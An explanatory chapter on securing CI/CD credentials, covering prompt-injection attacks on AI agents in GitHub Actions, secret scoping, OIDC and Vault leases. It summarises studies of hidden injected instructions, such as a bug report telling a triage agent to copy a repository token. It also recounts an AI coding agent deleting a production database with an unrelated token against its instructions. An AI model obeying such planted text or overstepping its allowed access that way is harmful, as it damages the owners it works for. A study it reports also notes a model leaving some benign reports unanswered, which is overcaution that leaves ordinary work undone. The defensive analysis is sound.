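The GitInject repositories existed only for the experiment. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines real projects for the same weakness. The researchers collected 13,392 workflows that use AI actions, from 10,792 repositories, and wrote a program to trace text from strangers through each one. The program reported a problem if the text could influence an agent's tools or a model's answer that a later script acted on.

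The program flagged 519 cases. After checking each by hand, the researchers judged 496 exploitable, equal to about 4 percent of the number of workflows examined. Of these, 343 were new. Others had already reported the remaining 153, but the maintainers had not fixed them. The researchers formally reported 85 of the new cases, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 by the time of writing.

Most of the vulnerable workflows did not give the model any tools. In 419 of the 496, a later script acted on the model's answer. OpenAI's Codex repository had such a workflow. It put the title and text of each new bug report into a prompt that asked for suitable labels, and a separate job applied whatever labels came back. The worst outcome there may be a wrong label, but the same design is dangerous if the later job can run commands or edit code. Taking secrets away from the model does not fix this,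 because the later script has its own permissions.

In 391 cases an attacker could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and in 307 an attacker could influence a command or tool. Wang and colleagues did not count how many workflows would expose a secret, so 496 is not an estimate of possible thefts. They judged the cases by reading the workflows rather than attacking them, and some attacks may fail in practice because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs. But their program also missed some real problems, including 13 in a sample of 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised.

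A simple check on who started the workflow would block many of these attacks. The researchers found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach a sensitive point, and 362 of them had an effective check. Most of those checks came from the AI action itself, and maintainers had written their own in only 56 workflows. Yet of the 1,033 actions the researchers examined, only 21 offered a setting to control who could trigger them.

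### Attacks found on GitHub

Attackers try this, though not often. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI. Two thirds of these were notes that projects had left for their own agents, for example to stop two agents from taking the same task.

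Only 43 of the items were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, sixteen tried to use the agent for some other purpose, and eight tried to forge its decision, for example by telling it that a report had already passed review. Deciding what counted as an attack took a lot of manual work. Of the items that reached the final review, an AI classifier had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of those were real.

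More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the workflow. One bug report in the repository for Google's Gemini agent looked like an ordinary crash report but contained hidden instructions for the agent that sorts duplicate reports. They directed it to copy the repository token to a place where a later step might publish it.

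Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving all 43 to five newer models with imitation tools. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, carried out none. The fifth, a small, fast model called GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight, including four of the nineteen thefts and four of the eight forged decisions. Maintainers are likely to choose a cheap model like this for a job that runs on every new bug report.

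Each model gave only one response per attack, so this test can reveal a weakness but cannot show that a model is safe. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which blocked the attacks but left those bug reports unsorted. It still gave no answer for six of them when the hidden text was removed.

The count of 43 is a minimum because the search excluded visible instructions and the configuration files that worked well in *GitInject*. The researchers could not tell how many attacks succeeded because they did not have access to the targeted pipelines. On November 10, 2026, the hidden text of 34 of the 43 attacks was still online and unchanged, some of it in reports that maintainers had closed months earlier but that another agent could still read.

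### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can also misuse a credential when no attacker is involved. In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and its hosting provider, Railway, later published its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

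The two accounts agree on the main events. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, the company's test system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway, using a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting data. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

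Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. The backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the missing data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but the page for creating them did not make the choice clear, and Crane's token covered the whole account. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production database. A project token for managing the production system's domains might still have deleted it, because Railway's limits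 control where a token works rather than which operations it allows.

Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation afterward whether or not it is true. The project's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but it ran one anyway.

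The agent ran on a programmer's computer, but a build pipeline's runner can also hold forgotten credentials, especially if it keeps files between jobs. Nobody had given the agent this token, so a review of the secrets PocketOS provided for the task would not have revealed it. Railway has since changed its API so that deleted data can be recovered for 48 hours, whichever token requests the deletion.

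## Binding a stored secret to particular jobs

A team can limit which jobs can obtain a secret without changing the secret itself. For example, the date library's publishing token can stay in GitHub's store as a static credential, while GitHub sends it only to jobs that meet certain conditions. This is often easier than replacing the token because the registry doesn't have to support anything new.

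The broadest condition is which repositories can use the secret. If the organisation that owns the date library shares its cloud key only with selected repositories and leaves the library out, no workflow in the library can obtain the key, no matter who edits the workflow. By default, an organisation secret created with GitHub's command-line tool is available to every private repository but not to public ones such as the date library.

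### Environment secrets

According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a secret stored in an environment is available only to jobs that reference that environment. The date library's maintainers could create an environment called `release`, put the publishing token in it and name that environment in the publish job. The test job then couldn't receive the token, even if it requested every secret at once. The maintainers would also have to delete the old copy from the repository's store, because any workflow could still request it.

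Naming the environment gives little protection by itself, since anyone who can edit a workflow can add the same line, as the attackers did in the September 2026 campaign. Stronger protection comes from the rules an administrator attaches to the environment, because GitHub holds the job until it passes them.

One kind of rule limits the environment to certain branches and tags. Suppose `release` accepts only jobs from the main branch, and main requires two approvals for every change. An intruder with one maintainer's login can push a new branch containing a workflow that names `release`, but GitHub will block the job. To get the token this way, the intruder would need two reviewers to approve merging the workflow into main.

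Branch rules are easy to get wrong. One setting admits only protected branches, meaning those with rules on how people may change them, but if the repository has no such rules, it admits every branch. Another setting admits branches and tags whose names match a pattern. If the maintainers allowed any tag starting with "v", an intruder who could create tags might attach `v9` to a malicious commit and pass the check. To prevent this, the maintainers would need a separate rule on who can create those tags. In December 2025 GitHub changed how it checks branch rules for pull requests, because in some cases a run on a branch controlled by an outsider could have obtained environment secrets.

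An administrator can also require a job to be approved by a reviewer. Up to six people or teams can be listed as reviewers, and only one needs to approve. Reviewers can approve jobs they started themselves unless the administrator prevents self-review, so an intruder with a reviewer's login could start a job and approve it. Administrators can bypass the rules unless they turn that option off. A wait timer can delay a job by up to 30 days, which gives maintainers time to notice an unplanned release.

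Some of these protections require a paid plan for private repositories. On GitHub's free plan, environment secrets work only in public repositories. The Pro and Team plans add environment secrets and branch rules for private repositories, but required reviewers there need an Enterprise plan. A small company with a private repository may therefore be able to block jobs from the wrong branch but not hold them for approval.

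### Scoped secrets

In March 2026, GitHub announced a more general system, scoped secrets, as part of its security roadmap for Actions. The owner of a secret would attach conditions to the secret itself instead of relying on each job to name an environment. The conditions could specify repositories, branches, environments, or the identity or file path of a workflow. GitHub would deliver the secret only to runs that met the conditions.

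The date library's maintainers could, for example, bind the publishing token to `release.yml` on the main branch. An intruder's new workflow on a new branch would fail both conditions. The branch condition matters because the intruder could edit `release.yml` on another branch without changing its path. GitHub promised that modified or unexpected workflows would not receive credentials, but did not explain in the roadmap how it would recognise modified ones.

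With scoped secrets, GitHub says, secrets would also no longer pass implicitly when one workflow calls another. An organisation could bind a publishing token to one trusted workflow, and fifty repositories could call that workflow without holding the token themselves. The trusted workflow could still become a confused deputy if it published whatever archive a caller gave it.

GitHub aimed to release scoped secrets in public preview in three to six months and make them generally available in six, so both releases should have arrived by about the end of September. Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026. GitHub has released other parts of the roadmap, including lockfiles, which became generally available on October 28. For now, environments are the main way to bind a GitHub secret to particular jobs.

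### Who can manage secrets and start workflows

Write access to a GitHub repository has traditionally included powers that a programmer may not need, such as managing secrets. In the same roadmap, GitHub said it would remove this power from write access and leave it to administrators and people given a dedicated role. GitHub (2025) had already let organisations create custom roles that include managing secrets and environments, but that only let them give the power to more people. According to GitHub's instructions in July 2026, anyone with write access could still create a repository secret, and the planned restriction does not appear to have shipped since. Creating an environment secret in an organisation's repository, however, requires administrator access.

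The restriction would protect secrets from being changed more than from being stolen. For example, an intruder could no longer redirect the library's next backup to their own storage account by replacing the stored key. But the intruder could still write a workflow that requested the existing key, unless an environment or scoped secret prevented it.

The other power is starting workflows, which GitHub now lets projects separate from writing code. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reports that workflow execution protections became generally available on September 17, after a preview that began in June. An administrator writes rules listing the people, roles and apps that may start workflows, and the events that may trigger them. GitHub checks these rules before a run begins. Unless someone sets up the protections, people with write access can still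 start workflows by default.

A rule can cover a whole repository or particular workflow files. With a rule on the date library's release workflow, only two maintainers could start it, while everyone else's changes still started the tests. However, a rule on one file does not protect a secret that every workflow can request, because an intruder could request the publishing token from a new workflow file that the rule didn't cover. To prevent this, the maintainers would have to apply the rule to all workflows or keep the token in a restricted environment. The actor rule would not help if the stolen login belonged to one of the two permitted maintainers.

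These rules can also stop legitimate work, because an event missing from the list can't start any workflow the rule covers. Houwing's *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (2026) warns against accidentally blocking release automation, required checks or Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. An evaluate mode records what a rule would block without blocking it, but teams can use it for rules they write themselves only on GitHub Enterprise Cloud. Houwing advises teams on other plans to start with a small set of repositories.

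### The default block on pull_request_target

GitHub used the same system to restrict `pull_request_target`, the event that can give secrets to a workflow handling a stranger's pull request. It planned to block the event by default from November 2, 2026, but that day it postponed the change by a month (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). It scheduled two-hour trial periods on November 9 and 16, before the new date. In late November, GitHub's guide still listed the rule as in evaluate mode, with enforcement due on December 2.

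The block applies only to public repositories on github.com, not to private or internal repositories or to copies of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. It does not replace a suitable event policy that a project already has. Maintainers who need the event can write a policy that allows it for all workflows or only for certain files.

The default rule also blocks safe uses of the event, such as labelling pull requests, so some maintainers will have to allow the event. A project that did so to test outside code with a secret would be open to pwn requests again. The rule is more useful for forgotten workflows that nobody needs. It does not cover workflows triggered by a comment.

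GitHub also limits how these workflows can affect others through the cache, where pipelines often keep files that later runs can reuse to save time. A hostile pull request that changed cached files could affect a release job even if that job's own secrets were properly restricted. Workflows started by `pull_request_target` can therefore read the default branch's cache but not write to it, unless a maintainer overrides the restriction.

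### Narrowing what the credential permits

Environments, scoped secrets and execution rules all limit who receives a credential, but only the service that accepts it can limit what it permits.

npm introduced a more limited publishing token on September 18, 2026, which GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes. With a stage-only token, a workflow can submit a new version of a package but can't release it. A maintainer has to approve the version using two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. npm rejects any attempt to publish directly with the token. The feature is optional and doesn't change existing tokens, though npm plans to end direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication in January 2027.

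The name "stage-only" is misleading, because the token can also mark versions as deprecated and move dist-tags. A dist-tag is a label that points to a version, and people who don't ask for a particular version get the one tagged `latest`. A thief could point the date library's `latest` tag at an old release with a known flaw, without publishing anything new.

With trusted publishing, npm's method for releasing packages without a stored token, maintainers can avoid giving a workflow that power. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) explains that moving dist-tags is now a separate permission, off by default. A workflow can therefore stage releases without being able to change `latest`. Previously, trusted publishing did not cover dist-tags, so maintainers who had otherwise stopped using tokens had to keep a long-lived one to manage tags.

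In October, GitHub (2026) made similar changes to the permissions of its newer personal access tokens and of GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own access to repositories. Previously, an app that needed to create repositories also had to have permission to delete and transfer them, but now it can have permission only to create them. PocketOS had suffered from the same kind of bundling, since a token made for managing web domains could also delete a database.

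A second new permission lets a program grant or revoke an installed app's access to a repository. Organisations had often used an administrator's broad personal token for this. The new permission is narrower but still powerful, because whoever holds it can give other installed apps access to the repository.

### A compromised step in the release job

Suppose the maintainers have kept their ordinary publishing token but put it in the `release` environment. Only jobs from main can use the environment, and a second maintainer must approve each job. In the publish job, a third-party action scans the archive for known security flaws, and then a script uploads it. Only the upload script needs the token, but the scanner runs on the same runner.

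Attackers compromised a scanner of this kind, Aqua Security's open-source Trivy, in March 2026. According to *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026), a group called TeamPCP had used a pwn request to steal a token from Trivy in February, and the exposed credentials were not fully replaced afterward. On March 19 the attackers moved most of the version tags for two Trivy actions to malicious code. As in the tj-actions attack, the code searched the memory of each runner that used those tags.

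If the date library used one of those tags, the workflow file for its next release would be unchanged, the job would come from main, and the second maintainer would see no reason to refuse it. GitHub would then send the token to the runner, where the scanner could read it from memory. A scoped secret would not prevent this either, because the permitted workflow would be running on the permitted branch. A lockfile made before the attack would keep the old scanner in place until the maintainers updated it.

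| Where the maintainers keep the publishing token | An intruder pushes a workflow on a new branch | A hostile step runs in the test job | A hostile step runs in the publish job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository's store | Token exposed | Exposed only if the workflow requests it | Token exposed |
| Environment with no rules | Token exposed | Token not delivered | Token exposed |
| Environment limited to a protected main branch | Token not delivered | Token not delivered | Token exposed |
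| Scoped secret bound to the release workflow on main, as announced | Token not delivered | Token not delivered | Token exposed |

The table applies only if the test job has a read-only repository token, so that a hostile step in that job can't change the code that the publish job will run.

GitHub's branch and approval rules no longer apply once the attacker has copied the publishing token. GitHub checks those rules before sending the secret, whereas npm checks only whether the token is valid and what it permits. The attacker could publish from another computer months later if nobody had revoked the token. An expiring credential would shorten that period, but the maintainers' token is static. Trivy's incomplete replacement of its credentials shows that even a team that knows about a theft may miss something.

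The maintainers can protect the token from the scanner by moving the scan into a separate job that doesn't name the `release` environment. The publish job should take the archive directly from the build job, because a hostile scanner could alter any copy it passed on. The upload script would still have access to the token. If the maintainers replaced that script with a third-party upload action, they would have to trust the action with the token or use a broker that holds the token outside the runner. GitHub's verified creator badge would help them identify the action's publisher, but Houwing notes that it doesn't prove the code is safe.

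A stage-only token would limit the damage even if the scanner stayed in the publish job. The attacker could submit a malicious version, but a maintainer would have to approve it before anyone could install it from npm in the usual way. The attacker could still move the `latest` tag or deprecate good releases until someone revoked the token.

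## Credential leases: short-lived, per-request and single-use

A lease gives a credential an expiry time, so a stolen copy stops working even if nobody notices the theft. The way a service checks the credential determines how long the copy works and whether anyone can disable it sooner.

### A leased database account

Suppose the date library includes tables of public holidays, which a nightly job rebuilds from the maintainers' PostgreSQL database. The maintainers could create one database account and store its password in GitHub. Or they could use Vault, HashiCorp's server for storing and issuing credentials, to give the job a new account each night.

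An administrator must first give Vault its own database account with permission to create and delete other accounts. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* recommends creating a dedicated account and having Vault change its password so that only Vault knows it. The administrator then defines a role, which is a template for new accounts. It contains the database commands that create an account and limit what it can do, along with a default lifetime (one hour in HashiCorp's example) and a maximum (24 hours).

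Suppose the job starts at 2:00 in the morning.

1. The job sends Vault a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the repository and branch. Vault checks it and returns a Vault token for the job's later requests.
2. The job asks for an account under the `holidays-read` role. Vault checks whether its policies allow a job with that token to do this.
3. Vault generates a username and password, connects to the database with its own account and runs the role's commands.
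4. Vault records a lease for the new account and sends the job the username, password, lease ID and duration of one hour.
5. The job logs in to the database directly. If it needs more time, it asks Vault to renew the lease.
6. When the lease ends, Vault deletes the account.

HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that a renewal runs from the moment of the request. If the job asks for another hour at 2:40, the lease will end at 3:40, not 4:00. Vault can grant less time than the job asks for, so the job has to check the reply. Repeated renewals can't extend the account past the role's 24-hour maximum.

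An administrator can also revoke a lease early. Every lease ID begins with the path of the original request, so a single command can revoke all the accounts issued under one role. Revoking the job's Vault token revokes every lease the job obtained with it. Because each run has its own username, the maintainers can trace a strange query in the database's log to a particular run.

The password itself doesn't contain an expiry date, so unless the database enforces one, the account remains usable until Vault connects and deletes it. HashiCorp says only that this happens within a reasonable time of the lease expiring. For some databases, the role's commands can include the expiry time, so the database can enforce it too. Vault also needs permission to delete the account. According to HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026), Vault needed full administrator rights to revoke leases on Microsoft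 SQL Server until a fix in May 2026.

A lease can last for weeks. The sample output in HashiCorp's *Manage dynamic credential leases* includes a database account with a lease of 768 hours, or 32 days. A thief who copied the account's password on the first day could use it for a month unless someone revoked the lease.

### Permission to read a stored password

Vault can also store an ordinary password and let a job read it for a limited time. Suppose the maintainers store the password of a permanent database account there, and the nightly job's Vault token expires after ten minutes. After that, the job can't use the token to read the password, but a copy it has already made will still work, because the database doesn't check whether the holder still has permission to read the password from Vault.

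This is easy to overlook. HashiCorp notes that Vault's key-value store, which holds passwords of this kind, doesn't issue leases but sometimes returns a lease duration anyway. A maintainer could mistake that duration for the password's lifetime.

Vault can change the password of a permanent account automatically. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* calls this a static role, as opposed to a dynamic role, under which Vault creates and deletes accounts. With a static role, a stolen password works until the next change. In one of HashiCorp's examples, Vault changes the password every Saturday at midnight and has an hour to do it. A password stolen on Sunday would therefore work for almost a week, or almost two weeks if the change failed during that hour, because Vault would wait until the following Saturday to try again.

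### How a job proves its identity

In the database example, the job had to prove its identity to Vault. Using a stored Vault password would have replaced one static credential with another. Workload identity removes the need for a stored password because GitHub can identify the running job and sign a statement about it. GitHub does this with OpenID Connect, a standard for signed identity statements that many cloud providers accept.

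Suppose another job backs up the holiday database to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. An administrator first configures AWS to accept GitHub's signatures, creates an AWS role that can write to the backup storage, and writes a rule specifying which GitHub jobs can use the role.

When the job runs, one of its steps requests an identity token from GitHub. GitHub fills in the details of the run and signs the token. The shortened example below uses an invented repository, but its fields, called claims, come from GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*.

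```json
{
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-org/dates:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "repository": "example-org/dates",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "workflow_ref": "example-org/dates/.github/workflows/backup.yml@refs/heads/main",
  "event_name": "schedule",
  "iat": 1632493567,
  "exp": 1632493867
}
```

The audience, `aud`, identifies the service that should accept the token. The subject, `sub`, combines the main facts about the job in one string, here the repository and branch. The last two claims are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds. These two values come from the sample token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* and are 300 seconds apart, so the job has five minutes to use the token.

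The job sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature and the expiry time and then applies the administrator's rule. In simplified form, the rule might be:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-org/dates:ref:refs/heads/main"
}
```

Both claims match exactly, so AWS returns a temporary credential for the backup role. The maintainers don't have to store an AWS key in GitHub, and an intruder who requests every stored secret won't find one.

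GitHub describes the cloud provider's credential as available only for the duration of the job, but on AWS it expires at a set time, whether or not the job has finished. According to AWS, credentials for a role last one hour by default, and an administrator can extend this to 12 hours. With the default, if the backup takes five minutes, a stolen copy could work for another 55 minutes after it ends.

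A job needs the `id-token: write` permission to request identity tokens, and once a workflow grants it, any step in that job can request one. If the compromised scanner from the earlier example ran in the backup job, it could get its own identity token and exchange it for an AWS credential, without stealing one from another step. The maintainers can prevent this by running the scanner in a separate job without the permission. Despite the word "write" in its name, the permission doesn't let the job change anything on GitHub.

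### Rules that admit the wrong job

The protection depends on the administrator's rule. GitHub's AWS guide includes an example rule with a wildcard, a symbol that matches any text. For the date library, that rule would accept any subject beginning with `repo:example-org/dates:`.

| Job | End of the subject | Rule requiring the main branch | Rule with the wildcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup on main | `ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepted | Accepted |
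| Intruder's workflow on a new branch | `ref:refs/heads/fix-typo` | Refused | Accepted |
| Test of a pull request from a branch in the repository | `pull_request` | Refused | Accepted |
| Job that names the `release` environment | `environment:release` | Refused | Accepted |

With the wildcard, an intruder who can push a branch can write a workflow that requests the AWS credential, much as they could request a secret from the repository's store. The credential would expire sooner than a stored key, but the intruder could run the workflow again to get another. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* calls such wildcard rules "extremely common" but gives no count. It also describes broader rules that trust every repository in an organisation.

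Even the exact rule may be too loose, because it accepts any workflow on the main branch that has permission to request identity tokens. An administrator can narrow it by having GitHub include the path of a reusable workflow in the subject. The path is also available as a separate claim, `job_workflow_ref`. AWS (2026) announced support for some of GitHub's custom claims in February, although GitHub's AWS guide still says that AWS can't check custom claims.

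If a job names an environment, the subject contains the environment's name in place of the branch. A rule that requires `environment:release` therefore relies on GitHub to check the branch. If the environment has no branch rules, an intruder can name it in a workflow on any branch and get a matching subject.

A rule that doesn't check the subject can be far more dangerous. GitHub signs tokens for all its customers under the same issuer name, so a signature shows only that the job ran on GitHub, possibly in a stranger's repository. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* explains that AWS now rejects new or edited rules for GitHub that omit the subject. A later version of the page allows a check of `job_workflow_ref` instead. AWS doesn't apply this requirement to an existing rule until someone edits it, so an old rule can remain unsafe.

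An exact match can also fail if a name gets a new owner. Suppose `example-org` gave up its name on GitHub and a stranger registered it. The stranger could create a repository called `dates` and get tokens with the same subject as before. If the old AWS rule still existed, AWS would accept them.

To prevent this, GitHub (2026) added permanent numbers to the subject, as in `repo:example-org@123456/dates@456789`. The numbers identify the original organisation and repository, and a new owner of the same names would have different numbers. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026 use the new format. Other repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in.

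The first version of this fix joined each name and number with a hyphen, which GitHub also allows in names. Someone could have registered an organisation called `example-org-123456` and created a repository there called `dates-456789`. Under the old format, that repository's jobs would have had the same subject as the real date library's jobs under the new one. BoostSecurity reported the problem in April, and GitHub disabled the feature about an hour later. GitHub then reissued it with the @ sign, which can't appear in those names. BoostSecurity found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

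### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing, which npm and other package registries offer in place of a stored token, uses the same exchange. The publish job gets an identity token from GitHub and sends it to the registry. The registry checks its claims against the repository and workflow that the maintainer registered, then returns a short-lived publishing credential.

Registries identify a repository's owner in different ways. BoostSecurity reports that PyPI, the registry for Python packages, ignores the subject string and checks the owner's permanent number when deciding whether to allow a release. So the hyphen trick would not have worked there. npm, RubyGems and crates.io ask maintainers to enter the names of the owner and repository. BoostSecurity couldn't tell whether those registries convert the names to permanent numbers internally. If they don't, a recycled name could be a risk.

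The registry receives a token that identifies the job. If AWS accepted the same token, a compromised registry could use it to obtain the job's AWS credential. AWS can prevent this by accepting only tokens whose audience claim names AWS. GitHub's default audience is the URL of the repository's owner, which doesn't identify the receiving service, so a job that uses several services is safer if it requests a separate token for each, with a different audience.

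### Why a signed token can't always be withdrawn

If a maintainer discovers that someone has copied an identity token, GitHub may have no way to stop another service from accepting it. According to HashiCorp's *Vault OAuth resource server*, Vault, for example, verifies a token's signature with the issuer's public keys, which it may have saved earlier, and then checks claims such as the audience and expiry time. Vault doesn't contact the issuer about the particular token, so it wouldn't detect an attempt by the issuer to cancel it.

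A service can check a signed token using the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer each time. If a token is stolen, the issuer could stop using the signing key, but that would affect every other token signed with it, and services with a saved copy of the public key might keep accepting the stolen token. For an identity token that lasts five minutes, it is usually easier to wait for it to expire. A stolen token that lasts for hours is a more serious problem.

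Since September 2026, Vault has let administrators revoke a signed token that agents or other programs use to access it. The revocation applies only within Vault. HashiCorp notes that the token can still work with other services because nobody can change a signed token once it has been issued.

AWS's temporary credentials present a similar problem, which its documentation describes in two ways. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that they can't be revoked before they expire. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says they can, but that an administrator must also change permissions to stop an attacker from using them. The two accounts are compatible in practice because the credential stays valid but AWS checks its permissions on every request. An administrator can therefore make it useless by denying those permissions.

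AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that denies every request using a credential issued before a chosen time. If the date library's maintainers discovered a theft at 3:00, they could block all the backup role's credentials issued before then. Legitimate jobs with older credentials would need new ones. The maintainers would also have to remove the hostile workflow or tighten the rule that admitted it, because otherwise the attacker could get a new credential at 3:01.

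A leased database account is easier to revoke. The database looks up the account at each login, so new logins with the stolen password fail once Vault has deleted the account.

### Response wrapping

Sometimes one program fetches a secret and another uses it. For example, a deployment tool might get a database password from Vault and pass it to a new machine. The password could end up in a log or settings file on the way. Vault's response wrapping reduces this risk by giving the deployment tool a single-use token to pass on instead of the password.

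HashiCorp's *Response wrapping* describes the process. The deployment tool requests the password from Vault and specifies how long the wrapping token should last, such as one minute. Vault stores the response, including the password, and returns only the wrapping token and some details about it. The tool sends the token to the new machine, which redeems it with Vault for the password. The token works only once, so a copy left in a log is useless after the machine has redeemed it.

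If a thief redeems the token first, the new machine's attempt fails. The thief has the password, but the failure alerts the maintainers, who can change it or revoke its lease. The attempt could also fail because the machine started slowly and the token expired. HashiCorp recommends investigating either way and using Vault's audit log to check whether anyone redeemed the token. Maintainers should also treat a token that never arrives as a warning, since someone may have intercepted it.

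A thief might try to hide the theft by redeeming the token, reading the password and wrapping it in a new token for the intended machine. To detect this, the machine should look up a token's creation path, which records the request that produced it, before redeeming the token. If the machine expected a password from `secret/holidays` but the path shows that someone wrapped existing data, someone may already have read the password. For stored passwords, HashiCorp advises checking the full path, because a thief might substitute a token for another secret in the same store.

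A single-use wrapping token can be long-lived. For example, an organisation can keep an important signing key in a long-lived wrapping token for emergencies and check from time to time whether anyone has redeemed it. If nobody has, that is evidence that nobody has seen the key.

Only the wrapping token is single-use. Once the new machine has redeemed it, the machine has an ordinary password, which hostile code there could copy. If the password belongs to a permanent account, the copy works until someone changes the password. If Vault created the account under a one-hour lease, the copy works for up to an hour, or longer if someone renews the lease. Wrapping protects a secret in transit, so a team that also wants to limit the secret's use afterward needs to wrap a short-lived credential.

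### Vault's authorization for AI agents

A backup job makes the same few requests every night, so an administrator can write a narrow policy for it in advance. An AI agent's requests depend on its task and on what it reads, so a narrow policy is harder to write in advance. An administrator who tries to cover every possible task may give the agent far more access than any one task requires.

HashiCorp addressed this with a feature that puts a list of permitted actions in the agent's signed token. It is part of Vault Enterprise, the paid edition, and became generally available on September 1, 2026, after a public beta that began in June. An administrator registers the agent in Vault and sets which identity provider Vault should trust. That provider issues the agent a token, which the agent presents with each request. Vault checks both each time, and any internal token it creates lasts only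 for that request.

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to find out why the library has the wrong date for a holiday. The agent's token might include the following list, based on an example HashiCorp published with the original announcement.

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "vault:path_access",
    "path": "database/creds/holidays-read",
    "capabilities": ["read"]
  }
]
```

The agent can use this token to get a temporary account for the holiday database. If a hostile bug report leads it to request the publishing token as well, Vault denies the request because that token's path isn't on the list.

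The list in an agent's token can restrict the agent's access but can't extend it. According to HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?*, when an agent acts for a person, Vault allows only what the person's permissions, the agent's ceiling and the token's list all permit. For example, the maintainer may be allowed to read the holiday database and the publishing token, while the agent's ceiling allows the database and a trial calendar key. If the identity provider mistakenly listed all three in the agent's token, the agent could still obtain only the database account. When an agent acts on its own, Vault checks the token's list against the agent's own policy.

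HashiCorp's *Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)* explains that the list can also restrict a request's parameters, as well as its path and action. By default, Vault rejects an agent's token if it has no list. Administrators can make the list optional while they move older systems to the new method, but an agent whose token has no list can then do everything its other policies allow.

HashiCorp's */sys/config/oauth-resource-server* includes an example profile for GitHub Actions tokens that makes the `authorization_details` list mandatory. However, GitHub's reference doesn't include that list among the claims in its tokens, so an agent that presented its GitHub token directly would be refused unless an administrator made the list optional. To keep the per-request limits, the team would need another identity provider to issue a token with the list.

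The identity provider's decision matters as much as Vault's. If it approves whatever the agent requests, the list may include far more than the task needs, and only the other policies will limit the agent. "Per-request" means that Vault checks each request, but the same token can be used for several requests until it expires. Vault's own checks can also fail. In October 2026, HashiCorp fixed a flaw that could cause some policy names to resolve to Vault's root policy, which gives full access.

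*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should authorize each action when an agent uses a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. It connects this to the older security principle of checking every access attempt, and treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem.

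Vault's new feature meets that standard for requests to Vault but not for what the agent does afterward. Once the agent has the holiday database account, it can run any query the account permits without making another request to Vault. If the list had allowed the agent to read a stored password, it could keep using that password after its signed token expired. To check each query, the maintainers would need another service between the agent and the database, or controls in the database itself.

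Surapani and colleagues also note that checking each action separately may not be enough, because an agent could make many requests that are harmless individually but together reveal or change too much. They call limits on this combined effect "aggregation bounds" and count them among the main unresolved problems.

### Five properties of a credential

A short-lived credential can work many times before it expires, and a single-use credential can stay valid for months if unused. The table below separates five properties that are easy to confuse.

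| Property | Meaning | Example that has it | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | It soon stops working without anyone having to act | A GitHub identity token that lasts five minutes | It isn't generally revocable, because other services don't ask GitHub whether it is still valid |
| Per-request | A service decides whether to grant it each time someone asks | A stored password that Vault gives an agent after checking the request | It isn't short-lived, because the password works until someone changes it |
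| Single-use | It works once | A Vault wrapping token | It isn't sender-bound, because a thief can redeem it first |
| Revocable | Someone can stop it from working before it expires | A leased database account | It isn't single-use, because the job can log in repeatedly |
| Sender-bound | It works only for a holder who can also prove possession of a particular key | An access token bound to a job's private key | It isn't single-use, because the job can use it until it expires |

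Most of the credentials described so far are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. Sender-binding links a credential to a private key that the job keeps, so a thief who copies only the credential from a log can't use it. Ena Infrastructure's *Ena OAuth 2.0 Interoperability Profile*, a set of rules for systems that use the OAuth authorization standard, covers two methods. With DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), the job uses its key to sign a short proof for each request. With mutual TLS, the job proves that it has the key when it opens an encrypted connection.

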